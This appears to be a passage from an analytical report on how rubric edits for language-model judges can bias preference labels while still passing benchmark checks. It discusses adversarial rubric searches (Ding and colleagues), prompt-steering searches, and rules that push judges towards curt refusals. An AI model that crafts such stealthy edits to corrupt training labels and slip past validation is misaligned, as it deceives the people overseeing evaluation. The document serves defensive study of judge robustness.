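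Similar cancelling occurs with language-model judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in judges that work as agents, gave each judge a cue that pointed towards one verdict. For the most robust judge, harmful and helpful flips roughly cancelled, so its accuracy hardly changed. For the least robust judge, harmful flips clearly outnumbered helpful ones. Because such flips can cancel, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which varied the judge set-up of the Arena-Hard benchmark, measures the share of changed verdicts separately from the change in the total, and compares these changes with those between repeat runs.

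### Absence

If a topic makes up 0.1% of requests, a random benchmark of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing no pairs on that topic. In that case, errors on the topic can't lower overall agreement, however bad the clause is. If the benchmark contains one on-topic pair and the clause flips the judge's label from right to wrong, agreement falls by 0.1 percentage points. A team would need about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one on-topic pair, and about 20,000 to expect the 20 pairs in the dose example.

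The same topic can matter much more once labelling begins. A run of 100,000 comparisons would contain about 100 on-topic pairs, and the clause would flip the labels on around 60 of them.

That comparison assumes that the benchmark and the later data have the same mix of requests. They often don't, and the formula then has to be applied to each set with its own s. Suppose a company checks its rubric on a benchmark of general conversation, where dose questions are 0.1% of requests, and then uses it to label data for a pharmacy assistant, where they are 30%. If L is 0.60 on both and there are no gains elsewhere, agreement is expected to fall by 18 points on the pharmacy data, but the company sees only the expected 0.06-point fall on the benchmark.

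When the benchmark has no items on the clause's topic, the clause can change labels only if the judge wrongly applies it to other topics. At the 1% rate of misapplication assumed earlier, about six labels would flip, and a reviewer who read those items might notice that they all concerned neighbouring topics.

### Whether correcting for chance helps

Two labellers who picked winners by tossing coins would agree half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative to raw agreement, corrects for this:

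κ = (A − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here A is agreement, and e is the agreement expected if the judge and the reference labelled independently, each at its own label rates. Kappa is 0 when A equals e and 1 when the judge and the reference match perfectly.

When each of the two labels is the correct one for half the items, e is 0.5. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that kappa is then 2A − 1. Pairwise benchmarks are usually close to this balance if they put the better response first about as often as second. At this balance, the dose clause lowers kappa from 0.460 to 0.436. That is twice the fall in agreement, but the standard error also doubles, to 0.028, so the clause's effect is no easier to detect.

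Unbalanced labels affect the level of kappa more than its usefulness for comparing two rubrics on the same benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that kappa was on average 38.6 points below raw agreement on MT-Bench, which has three possible labels, but only 10.2 points below on RewardBench. It attributes the larger gap to a chance agreement rate of about one in three. That rate can't fully explain the gap, because it would give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78 for raw agreement of 80–85%, while the paper reports about 0.48. Still, kappa on one benchmark is clearly a poor guide to what counts as a good kappa on another.

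Computing kappa between the judge's old and new labels doesn't reveal the bias either. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) derives that this kappa equals 1 − (flip rate)/(1 − e), where e is the agreement expected by chance. For 12 flips in 1,000, kappa is 0.976, which most people would read as near-perfect consistency.

Dilution affects kappa much as it affects agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a rubric with an easy criterion that applies to 80% of items and has a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85. Averaging the two kappas with equal weight gives 0.55, which makes the weak criterion easier to see.

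Kappa can be more useful when reported with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the two are equal when the judge gives the positive label as often as the humans do, and that kappa is closer to zero when the rates differ. A one-sided clause changes the judge's rate. For that change to show, the positive label has to mean "the more cautious response wins", so someone must first mark the more cautious response in each pair. If the label means only "response A wins", a shift towards caution will cancel out across positions. The shift is also tiny on the full benchmark. If the judge and the reference each favoured the cautious response half the time before the edit, 12 flips would leave phi and kappa within 0.03% of each other.

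On the topic slice, comparing kappa with phi can reveal a shift that agreement misses. In another example with 20 dose questions, the reference favours the referral in 10. The clause raises the judge's referrals from 6 to 18, and of the 12 flips, 6 are corrections and 6 are new errors. Agreement stays at 60% and kappa at 0.20, but phi rises from 0.22 to 0.33, so the gap between kappa and phi grows from 0.02 to 0.13. Counting referrals shows the same shift more simply. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly recommend publishing the table of right and wrong labels of each kind, because agreement, kappa and phi all stay the same if the counts of the two kinds of error are swapped.

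Correcting for chance within a topic can also either reveal a problem or obscure it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a category of misuse in which judges' verdicts overlapped heavily but chance-corrected agreement was near zero or even negative, so raw agreement would have been misleading. In the original dose example, raw agreement is the better warning because it drops by 60 points. Kappa starts at only 0.22, because the reference favours the informative response in 19 of the 20 pairs, and falls to 0.01, which looks like a poor judge getting a little worse.

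Any coefficient is imprecise on so few pairs. For example, 75% agreement on 20 pairs has a standard error of about 10 points. The same problem affects the smallest dataset in *Grounded but Not Immune*, where the most striking result, a 77% flip rate for one judge, comes from 36 of 47 items.

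## What searches over rubric wordings have found

Ding and colleagues tried many rubric wordings to find the most harmful edit that would still pass a benchmark. Checking proposed edits one at a time can't show how much harm the benchmark could miss, because the worst edit that would pass may not have been proposed yet.

### The worst rubric that still passes

Let R₀ be the current rubric and R a possible replacement. Write B(R) for the judge's agreement with the reference labels on the benchmark when it follows R, and T(R) for its agreement on the target domain. The search is then a constrained optimization problem:

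choose R to maximize T(R₀) − T(R), subject to B(R) ≥ B(R₀) − ε

Here ε is the largest loss of benchmark agreement that the team will tolerate. Without this constraint the problem would be trivial, because a rubric with an instruction to pick the worse response would do enormous damage. The constraint excludes that rubric, which would fail the benchmark, and leaves only rubrics that score about as well on the benchmark as the current one.

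Ding and colleagues define rubric-induced preference drift by two conditions, which an edit must meet for some small tolerance ε ≥ 0 and some margin τ > 0:

- Agreement falls on the target domain: T(R) < T(R₀) − τ
- Agreement holds up on the benchmark: B(R) ≥ B(R₀) − ε

The dose clause meets both conditions for the company that labels pharmacy data when ε is 1 point and τ is 5 points. The expected losses for that company were 0.06 points on the benchmark and 18 points on the target.

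Neither condition depends on why someone made the edit, so an honest mistake can qualify. If τ is a fraction of a point, many harmless edits will seem to cause drift because agreement always moves a little.

Ding and colleagues also call the drift "directional", but their formal condition requires only that labels move away from the reference. Targeted label bias also requires the labels to shift in a consistent direction, such as towards caution. Agreement with the reference can't establish this on its own, because a rubric so confusing that the judge guessed would lower agreement to about 50% without any consistent preference. The flipped pairs that the researchers discuss do suggest a consistent preference for shorter and less engaged answers, but they discuss only a handful.

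For ordinary classifiers, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a "Rashomon set" as all the models whose error on a test set is at most ε above that of a reference model. These models can still give different predictions for the same case. The rubrics that pass a benchmark form the same kind of set, since agreement is one minus error. A passing result therefore doesn't show a reviewer how a rubric differs from the others that pass.

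### The main experiment

Ding and colleagues built four benchmark–target pairs from five preference datasets. The two helpfulness pairs used UltraFeedback as the benchmark, and their targets were the real-world and creative-writing requests in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two responses. The two harmlessness pairs used PKU-SafeRLHF as the benchmark with RMB as the target, and Anthropic's hh-rlhf as the benchmark with PKU-SafeRLHF as the target. They later added three more pairs, two of which swap the roles of the harmlessness datasets. They used each dataset's own labels as the reference.

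The search repeatedly generated new wordings, discarded those that did too badly on the benchmark, and favoured those with the lowest agreement on the target. The results below use Qwen3-14B as the judge and 1,000 test pairs per dataset, held out from the search. Each name gives the benchmark first and the target second.

| Pair | Benchmark agreement, before → after | Target agreement, before → after | Target loss |
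|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 27.9 points |
| Ultra-Real | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 9.5 points |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 7.1 points |
| Ultra-Creative | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 4.6 points |
| Ultra-Problem | 72.8% → 73.0% | 61.5% → 57.6% | 3.9 points |
| SafeRLHF-Anthropic | 69.5% → 70.3% | 67.3% → 64.1% | 3.2 points |
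| RMB-SafeRLHF | 81.7% → 85.6% | 69.0% → 67.4% | 1.6 points |

On SafeRLHF-RMB, a reviewer who checked only the benchmark would have seen a two-point improvement. But on the target, the judge's agreement with the reference fell from five pairs in six to little better than chance. At least 279 of the 1,000 labels must have flipped, because each flip can change agreement by only one pair.

On Ultra-Real, the judge fell from 11.9 points above chance to 2.4 points above, losing about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. It lost about the same proportion on SafeRLHF-RMB, but the drop in points was larger there because it started much further above chance.

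The other five pairs lost between 1.6 and 7.1 points, and the smallest loss is weak evidence. A loss of 1.6 points is a net change of 16 labels, and 100 random flips would typically produce a net change of about 10. On Ultra-Creative, the rubric had passed the benchmark check on the pairs used for selection but fell 0.7 points short on the test pairs. Chance could easily explain that shortfall, though a team that required no loss on a fresh sample would have rejected the rubric.

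The headline figure of 27.9 points is therefore an outlier, almost three times the next largest loss. It is also the figure readers are most likely to see first. The abstract *When Rubrics Backfire* presents the same finding as a failure of validation and leaves out the attacker. It reports 27.9 points as the maximum loss and doesn't mention the typical loss.

### How much is ordinary overfitting

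Tuning a rubric on one dataset risks making it worse on another. To separate this effect from deliberate targeting, Ding and colleagues ran the same search guided only by the benchmark. They also tried three other ways of producing rubrics. One generated random rewordings that followed general guidelines for a good rubric, without feedback on the resulting labels. The other two, a few-shot rewrite and a general prompt optimizer called TextGrad, had access to target examples. The table gives target agreement for Qwen3-14B under each method's final rubric.

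| Pair | Starting rubric | Benchmark-only search | Random rewordings | Few-shot rewrite | TextGrad | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 57.2% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 57.8% | 57.3% | 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 79.8% | 54.7% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 67.7% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 62.7% |

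On Ultra-Real, the benchmark-only search accounts for 1.5 points of the 9.5-point drop in target agreement, so overfitting explains little of the drop. On SafeRLHF-RMB, overfitting explains none of it, because the benchmark-only rubric raised target agreement by 2.4 points.

On Anthropic-SafeRLHF, by contrast, the benchmark-only search lost 4.7 points, about two-thirds of the 7.1 lost by the targeted search, even though its objective did not favour damage to the target. Access to the target added only 2.4 points, or 24 labels in 1,000. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the same benchmark-only rubric lost 3.8 points and the targeted one 3.9. For that judge, a team that had only tuned its rubric on the benchmark would have done about as much damage as someone trying to cause it.

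Ding and colleagues write that this baseline used no target data during the search, but also that every method chose its final rubric by target agreement on a separate set of pairs. If that includes the baseline, it involves some targeting and overstates the harm from honest tuning.

The random rewordings may be the most uncomfortable result for a well-meaning team. Nobody steered their wording towards the target, yet on Ultra-Real the chosen rewording lowered target agreement by 4.7 points, half the drop from the full search, while benchmark agreement rose slightly. The researchers picked the rewording with the worst target agreement from up to 30, so a typical one presumably lowered it less. But a team that picks among such rewordings by benchmark score cannot tell whether it has picked a typical one or the worst.

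Other methods sometimes did more damage than the full search. On Anthropic-SafeRLHF, TextGrad lowered target agreement by 8.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the search. Across three judges and four dataset pairs, the search produced the lowest target agreement in seven of 12 cases and tied in one, while another method produced lower agreement in the other four. On SafeRLHF-RMB, the few-shot rewrite alone lowered target agreement by 23.9 points, although it also fell 1.9 points short on the benchmark's test pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that using the target to choose rubrics can greatly reduce target agreement, and weaker evidence that the particular search matters.

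### What the benchmark and target labels measure

An edit can also reduce agreement on a target because the two datasets' labels reflect different preferences. Ding and colleagues describe all five as human-preference datasets, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model's ratings, while Chatbot Arena's come from users' votes. A wording that improves agreement with the model's ratings may not improve agreement with the users' votes. With the starting rubric, the judge already did about 11 points worse on real-world requests than on UltraFeedback.

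The harmlessness datasets may differ in a similar way. In one pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user asks whether the assistant cheats at games. Both responses say no, and one adds that cheating is unfair to other players. Both are harmless, but the reference label favours the longer one. A rule about harm can't decide between two harmless responses, so the labeller must use some other criterion. If the labels in one dataset favour explanation in such cases and those in another favour brevity, no rubric can match both sets of labels.

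This could well explain Anthropic-SafeRLHF, where tuning on the benchmark alone raised agreement on the benchmark by 1.3 points but lowered it by 4.7 on the target. It less easily explains SafeRLHF-RMB, where the benchmark-only search found a rubric that improved agreement on both datasets, to 72.2% and 85.0%, so their conventions do not generally conflict. In that case, the benchmark seems to have tested little of whatever the damaging rubric changed.

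Swapping the two datasets supports that reading. With RMB as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the search could lower target agreement by only 1.6 points. A rubric that sharply lowers agreement on RMB can't pass a check on RMB. The judge's agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF also started lower, at 68.6%, but it could still have fallen by much more than 1.6 points. How well a benchmark protects a target apparently depends on which dataset is the benchmark, and the team could not have told from the 68.6% score that checking rubrics on PKU-SafeRLHF would protect RMB so poorly.

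### Other judges

Ding and colleagues gave the Qwen3-14B rubrics, unchanged, to two judges that had played no part in selecting them, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. Target agreement fell in all eight combinations of judge and pair, by 2.1 to 21.7 points, though in seven of them it fell less than it had for Qwen3-14B. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a fully independent test, because it also wrote the candidate wordings.

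Benchmark agreement was less dependable after the switch, falling by 0.5 to 1.5 points in three of the eight combinations. A team that reran the benchmark after changing its judge and accepted no loss would have caught those three, but a team that tolerated a loss of up to 1.5 points would have missed all three.

The researchers then repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B as the judge and described the harmlessness results as weaker and more mixed. They summarized these results using the gap between benchmark and target agreement, which is misleading when the judge starts out better on the target. On SafeRLHF-RMB, Gemma-3-27B's target agreement fell from 82.9% to 61.9%, but this shrank the gap from 24.2 points to 4.4, which could make the judge look more consistent. Target agreement fell in all 12 combinations they tested with these rubrics, though by only 1.1 points in one.

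This consistency contrasts with the essay-scoring experiment by Huynh and colleagues, in which the same edit helped one judge and hurt another. The results may differ because Ding and colleagues selected wordings with large effects. Such wordings probably state a preference plainly enough for most judges to follow, whereas extra context and sample answers leave more room for interpretation.

### From a whole dataset to one topic

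Ding and colleagues did not test a single-sentence edit aimed at one topic, but their results support some inferences about it. An editor who may add only one sentence has fewer rubrics to choose from than one who may rewrite everything, so the worst loss on a given target can't be greater. But a loss on a dataset is an average over its topics. If agreement on RMB fell by 27.9 points overall, it must have fallen by at least that much on some topics, and the loss on a single topic could be far larger.

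A narrow topic makes the benchmark constraint easier to meet. The full rewrites had to express general preferences that happened to harm the target without harming the benchmark, and such preferences may be hard to find. A topic-conditional clause applies only to its stated topic, so it leaves the rest of the benchmark unaffected. If the topic is rare, even a very harmful clause lowers overall agreement only slightly.

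The same rarity makes a harmful clause harder to find by search. A random sample of 1,000 target pairs would contain about 20 on a topic that makes up 2% of requests. If agreement on the topic is about 60%, the standard error on 20 pairs is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points

Suppose someone tests 30 rubrics that are equally good on the topic, with independent errors. The lowest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard errors below the mean, so chance alone would make the lowest-scoring rubric look about 22 points worse than it is.

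| On-topic pairs | Standard error | Apparent loss of the worst of 30 equal candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3 points |

The judge gives most pairs the same label under every rewording of a rubric, so the rewordings' errors are not independent. If each candidate changed a random 10% of the labels, the standard error of the change on 20 pairs would be about 7 points, and the worst of 30 candidates would appear to lose about 14 points. Noise of that size is still enough to hide a moderate effect. If the errors were independent, a rubric with a true loss of 10 points would come last among 29 harmless ones only about one time in six.

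A clause as strong as the one about medicine doses, which caused a 60-point drop on its topic, would have a noticeable effect even on 20 pairs. A search with little data on a topic would therefore tend to return either a very strong clause, whose flipped labels are the easiest to recognize as mistakes, or a harmless one that scored well by chance.

Ding and colleagues measured their reported losses on fresh pairs, so selection by chance doesn't inflate them. But it does affect honest teams. An optimizer that tests 30 equally good wordings on 1,000 benchmark pairs and keeps the best will show a gain of perhaps 2 or 3 points that will disappear on new data. If the chosen wording happens to contain a bad clause about a small topic, that gain can easily hide the loss the clause causes.

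### Searches over other prompts

Results like these show that a harmful wording exists, but not how often ordinary choices cause harm. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured both for social scientists who use language models to label texts. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and several paraphrases of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. In 94.4% of the cases where the true labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68.3% of the cases with a true difference, at least one combination reversed it.

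Combinations of model and prompt picked without any such aim led to wrong conclusions much less often, in about 31% of hypotheses for the strongest models and half for the smallest. Baumann and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, far less than the task or the model's general performance. The 94.4% figure therefore shows what someone can achieve by choosing freely among models and prompts, and is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. Their outcome also changes as soon as a result crosses a significance threshold, and changing a few labels can be enough to cause that.

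In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of the prompt. They searched for prompts that steer a model's answers without mentioning the task, using unrelated subjects such as a persona or a ritual. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-3.2-1B picked option A 81.5% of the time under a found prompt, compared with 35.2% when told outright to always pick the first answer. The prompts found for option A were not wholly unrelated to that answer, since they used themes of coming first.

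Other attempts failed. Qwen3.5-27B gave prime numbers as answers to arithmetic problems 65.7% of the time when told to directly, but only 15.4% of the time with the best prompt the search found. The prompts also transferred poorly between models. One that Batorski and colleagues found for OLMo-3-7B gave it 89.7% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, while two smaller models scored about 37% with the same prompt. The smaller models are weaker at mathematics anyway, but they did better with prompts found for them.

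Rubrics transferred much better between judges, probably because a rubric influences a judge mainly through the content of its instructions. Meaningless strings of characters could raise accuracy or produce wrong answers about as well as readable prompts, but they were much worse at making a model choose option A. Qwen3.5-27B chose A 99.7% of the time with readable prompts and 56.7% with meaningless strings. If judges behave similarly, a shift as specific as "prefer referrals on dose questions" will probably require readable text, which a reviewer could inspect.

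*CAIN* (2025) is the search that comes closest to targeting a narrow topic. It looked for system prompts that make a model answer selected questions wrongly and others normally, and it scored answers by F1, which measures how well they match the correct ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, replacing a handwritten prompt with the found one lowered F1 from 99.6 to 69.5 on the selected questions and from 69.2 to 61.0 on the others. GPT-4.1-nano's scores fell less, from 95.0 to 81.8 on the selected questions and from 62.5 to 56.8 on the others. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, with F1 falling by 47 points on the selected questions but rising slightly on the others.

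These tests used only 10 selected questions, so the exact figures mean little. Still, losses of 6 to 8 points on unrelated questions would fail any sensible benchmark check, which suggests that a search doesn't automatically produce precise targeting. A rubric clause can name its topic, which helps with targeting. The prompts in *CAIN* mostly lacked this advantage, and on average their text had almost no measurable similarity to the questions they affected. A reviewer who only searches a rubric for sentences that name a topic could miss a shift caused by this kind of wording, although nobody has shown that it can steer a judge's preferences on one topic.

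### Searching one's own rubric

The optimization problem is as useful to the team that owns the rubric as it is to an attacker. The team can use it to find how much its judge's labels on the target could change under other wordings that also pass the benchmark. If they could change a lot, the benchmark leaves those labels largely undetermined, and the current rubric's behaviour on the target is partly due to arbitrary choices of wording.

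Statisticians have a name for this kind of range. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes "hacking intervals", introduced by Coker, Rudin and King in 2021, which give the lowest and highest values of a statistic across all models of nearly equal accuracy. The rubrics tested by Ding and colleagues allow a rough version. Counting only those within one point of the starting rubric's benchmark agreement or above it, Qwen3-14B's agreement on each target had the following range:

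| Pair | Lowest target agreement | Highest target agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Creative | 54.5% | 59.1% | 4.6 points |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 61.3% | 69.8% | 8.5 points |
| Ultra-Real | 52.4% | 61.9% | 9.5 points |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 54.7% | 85.0% | 30.3 points |

The true ranges are probably wider, because these come from at most six rubrics per pair. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in a Rashomon set is generally infeasible, and the same is surely true of listing every possible wording of a rubric. So although a wide range is a clear warning, a narrow one may only mean that nobody has tried a wording that would widen it.

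The table relies on target reference labels, which a team usually lacks. It can still compare the labels that two passing rubrics produce. When the judge must pick a winner, exactly one of two differing labels matches the reference, so if two rubrics disagree on a share f of pairs, then:

- their agreement with the reference differs by at most f
- at least one of them is wrong on at least f ÷ 2 of all pairs

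On SafeRLHF-RMB, the rubrics at the two ends of the range must have disagreed on at least 303 of the 1,000 target pairs. A team could have discovered this without any reference labels, and could have concluded that one of the two rubrics was wrong on at least 15% of the pairs, though not which one.

For a suspected topic, the comparison needs only on-topic requests with two responses each, and several hundred of these cost far less than several hundred human labels. The alternative wordings should be ones the team might have adopted, since an absurd rubric that barely passes the benchmark would exaggerate the range. If the dose clause is among the candidates, the disagreements will concentrate on pairs where one response gives the dose and the other refers the user to a pharmacist. A pharmacist can then label a few dozen of these pairs.

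The same search can also look for a better wording. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes work that searches among equally accurate models for less discriminatory ones. A rubric team could likewise collect some reference labels on a sensitive topic and, among the wordings that pass the benchmark, choose the one that agrees best with those labels. The team would need to confirm the choice on new pairs, because when 30 wordings are tested on 20 pairs, luck raises the best score as much as it lowers the worst.

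## How reasonable such clauses look, and what careful reading can catch

A rubric sentence is an instruction, so a reviewer can't reject it for being false. Under the medicine-dose clause, the judge must accept a referral to a pharmacist, and pharmacists do know more about doses than a chat assistant. A clause like this can rest on a real consideration and still bias the labels by giving that consideration too much weight, applying it to requests where it doesn't belong, or leaving out something that should count against it.

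### Good advice in the wrong amount

Ding and colleagues published the rubrics their search found alongside the originals, and most of the text reads like good advice. Under the new rubric for Ultra-Real, the judge should prefer the more concise of two nearly equal responses and treat long preambles and unrequested summaries as drawbacks. This is easy to accept, since many people dislike padded answers. But under the original rubric, the judge was not to let length influence the verdict at all. The new one has a warning only against favouring long responses, and adds a preference for short ones.

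One of the random rewordings, which nobody had steered towards the target, favours depth instead of brevity. It rewards responses that go beyond a superficial answer and add context, and it considers completeness in close calls. Ding and colleagues include it because it also caused a strong drop on target data. So a rubric favouring brevity and one favouring depth both moved labels away from users' votes. Each is a sensible standard for a good answer, and a reviewer could not tell from the text how far the voters shared it.

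A preference can also be right for some requests and wrong for others. The rubric for Ultra-Creative penalizes extra context and explanation unless the user explicitly asks for them, which is fine for a question about the capital of Peru. But in one of the published cases, a user asks how a startup founder at a party might mention that they help businesses get noticed online. Response A offers one polished introduction. Response B offers two in different tones and comments on how people talk in that scene. The reference label is B, and the judge also picks B under the original rubric. Under the new rubric the judge picks A because the second suggestion "goes beyond the core task", although asking what the founder "might" say seems to invite more than one suggestion.

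The same rubric also omits some of the original's criteria. The original listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The replacement lists instruction compliance, accuracy, helpfulness with completeness, and clarity with conciseness. It drops depth and creativity, although the researchers then applied it to creative writing, and it mentions creativity only in a warning not to assume that the user wants "detailed creativity". An omission is harder to notice than a bad sentence because there is no text to object to, but comparing the two lists would quickly reveal this one.

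*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in rubrics that models write for a single request. A plausible rubric may fail to separate good answers from bad ones, reward an optional style, or penalize a valid alternative strategy. Brevity in creative writing is an example of an optional style. The dose clause penalizes a valid strategy, because it removes the advantage of stating the dose with suitable warnings.

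### Readers preferred the harmful rubrics

Ding and colleagues also asked readers to compare each original rubric with the replacement they had found, without knowing which was which, and choose the better one for judging responses. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 mini (a small OpenAI model) and human readers each made 30 evaluations per comparison, across four settings. The researchers randomized the order of the rubrics and counted a tie as half a win. Both models consistently preferred the replacements, and the human readers also favoured them, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

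This is the best available evidence that a harmful rubric can look better than the one it replaces. It is weaker evidence that the replacement rubrics are well made, but the researchers rely on it for that claim when they write that it rules out a degraded rubric as the explanation for the drift.

DeepSeek-V3 had written the replacements, so it may have preferred its own style, but that doesn't explain the preferences of GPT-4.1 mini or the human readers. The prompts for the model readers also suited the replacements. Under the harmlessness prompt, the models judged which rubric better penalizes "any form of enablement or compliance with harmful prompts". The found rubric for SafeRLHF-RMB makes "non-enablement" its core principle, so it should do well on that criterion even if judges using it overrate curt refusals. Under the helpfulness prompt, the models judged whether a rubric avoids a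 bias towards verbosity, which suits a rubric that favours short answers.

Both prompts also ask about clear procedures and consistent results. The original helpfulness rubric is one paragraph of general advice, while the replacements are more explicit, with headings, numbered criteria and rules for breaking ties. The readers were probably responding at least partly to that explicitness. An explicit rubric can make a judge more consistent even when its judgments are wrong.

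The sample is also small. If readers had no preference and their choices were independent, one rubric or the other would still win at least 20 of 30 evaluations about one time in ten. Repeated evaluations of the same two texts by one model are hardly independent, so 30 of them provide less evidence than evaluations by 30 separate readers.

These readers compared whole rubrics with no changes marked, and their task was to pick the better one, not to look for bias. Someone reviewing a single clause that they know is new would probably read it more critically. But a proposed edit usually comes with an explanation from the person who wants it, and a good explanation can make the clause more convincing.

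Direct evidence on how well people or models review changes to a prompt is hard to find, but *RubricBench* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It contains 1,147 pairwise comparisons, with criteria that experts derived from the instructions, and deliberately includes responses that look better than they are. It found a large gap between rubrics written by human annotators and those written by models, and even leading models struggled to specify valid criteria on their own. Writing criteria differs from reviewing them, but a model that can't work out which criteria matter for a request seems unlikely to notice that one is missing.

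The audit in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* is closer to a review. In it, a model caught every explicit rule but missed many that were worded less openly. A topic-conditional clause is an explicit rule, so a model reviewer would probably find it. The reviewer might not object to it, though, because the dose clause has nothing hidden in it.

### Two conditional rules in the published rubrics

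Under the found rubric for SafeRLHF-RMB, the judge first decides whether the user wants to cause real-world harm. If not, the safer response is the more accurate, helpful and coherent one, and a refusal gets no automatic credit. If so, the safest response is "a clear, simple refusal", and any elaboration on the harmful topic counts as less safe, including explaining why the act is wrong, discussing its consequences, or suggesting legal methods related to the same goal.

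There is a decent case for this rule. The half about benign requests guards against a judge that rewards needless refusals. The half about harmful requests covers responses that refuse but still reveal harmful information. For example, if a user wants to track down a former partner who has cut off contact, a response that declines to hack an account but lists public records to search still helps him find her.

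But "any elaboration" covers much more than leaks. Suppose a user asks for help spreading a false rumour that a colleague steals from the till. Response A declines, points out that a false accusation could cost the colleague his job and land the user in court, and suggests taking the real dispute to a manager. Response B declines in one short sentence. Nothing in A makes the rumour easier to spread. The original rubric gives A an advantage, because the third of its three criteria credits redirecting the user towards safer alternatives. Under the replacement, A counts as the less safe response. The edit reverses the stated preference for redirection whenever the judge classifies a request as harmful.

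The rule also changes how the judge compares two harmful responses. The original rubric lists potential severity as a criterion. In the replacement, the response with fewer specific, actionable steps is safer, and if both are equally detailed the judge should "choose arbitrarily". Suppose a user wants revenge on a neighbour, and one response explains how to sign him up for junk mail while the other explains, in as much detail, how to damage his brakes. The original rubric gives the judge a reason to prefer the junk mail response, but under the replacement the judge chooses arbitrarily. The replacement therefore adds random errors to the labels as well as a preference for curt refusals. In the blind comparison, the model readers were asked how well each rubric distinguishes between scales of harm, and they still preferred the replacement.

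This rule comes from the rubric with the largest drop in agreement in the study, 27.9 points on RMB. Ding and colleagues didn't test the rubric without the rule, so we can't tell whether the rule caused the drop. The cause could be the ranking of refusals, the arbitrary choices, misjudged intent, or some combination of these with the rest of the text.

The rule is also much broader than the dose clause because it depends on the user's intent rather than the subject. A great many requests in a dataset of harmful prompts will meet its condition, so dilution can't be the main reason the benchmark missed the damage.

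A second, narrower rule appears in the rubric for Anthropic-SafeRLHF, under the heading "Avoid Over-correction on Stereotypes". It covers requests for harmful generalizations, such as ranking groups of people. Under this rule, a response that refuses to generalize or gives a non-answer is safest, and if both responses engage, the less specific one is safer. But the judge should not penalize a response merely for naming geographic regions if the other makes an equally harmful generalization in vaguer terms.

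The rule's main effect is to rank the non-answer highest, although its heading suggests that it loosens something. Suppose a user asks which nationality is the laziest. Response A explains that differences in working hours come mostly from laws, wages and the kinds of jobs available, and that they can't be used to rank anybody's character. Response B says that it can't answer. A judge could rate the two equally, since A arguably refuses to generalize too. Or the judge could decide that A engages with the question, in which case B wins and the labels teach the assistant not to correct stereotypes. The wording allows both readings, although this is probably the choice that such a rule most often has to settle.

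The sentence about geographic regions is oddly specific for a general rubric. It may well be left over from one of the error examples that the rewriting model received, some of which had reversed labels. Other found rubrics have similar details, such as a fake Bitcoin address, a request for song lyrics, and invented conference names and bill numbers. Each detail probably comes from a particular case, so a reviewer can ask to see that case and check its reference label.

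No one has tested this rubric without its rule either, but the number of pairs the rule covers limits how much of the drop it could explain. Target agreement fell by 7.1 points, a net loss of 71 labels in 1,000. If only 20 of the 1,000 pairs involved requests to rank groups, and the judge applied the rule only to those pairs, the rule could account for at most 20 of the lost labels. Most of the drop would then come from the rest of the rubric, which includes a general preference for refusal and deflection on harmful requests.

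### When clarifying means choosing a reading

The study by Han and Kim is a useful comparison because nobody reversed any labels in it. They asked whether a team could use disagreement among its judges to find unclear criteria, then repair them without collecting new human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the contested criteria. It saw each criterion, the items on which the judges had split and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings.

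On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with the experts who had rated the same summaries did not detectably change. The difference in Kendall's tau was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

As a control, the same editor, Opus, used the same prompt to rewrite an equal number of criteria drawn at random from those the procedure had not selected. Alpha was 0.074 higher after Opus rewrote the contested criteria than after it rewrote the control criteria, so the extra consensus came from the choice of criteria and not merely from tidier text. Agreement with humans was lower after the targeted edits than after the control edits, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on a set of everyday dialogues, each on its own measure. All three intervals include zero, though the one for SummEval only just does, so this is only weak evidence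 of a difference.

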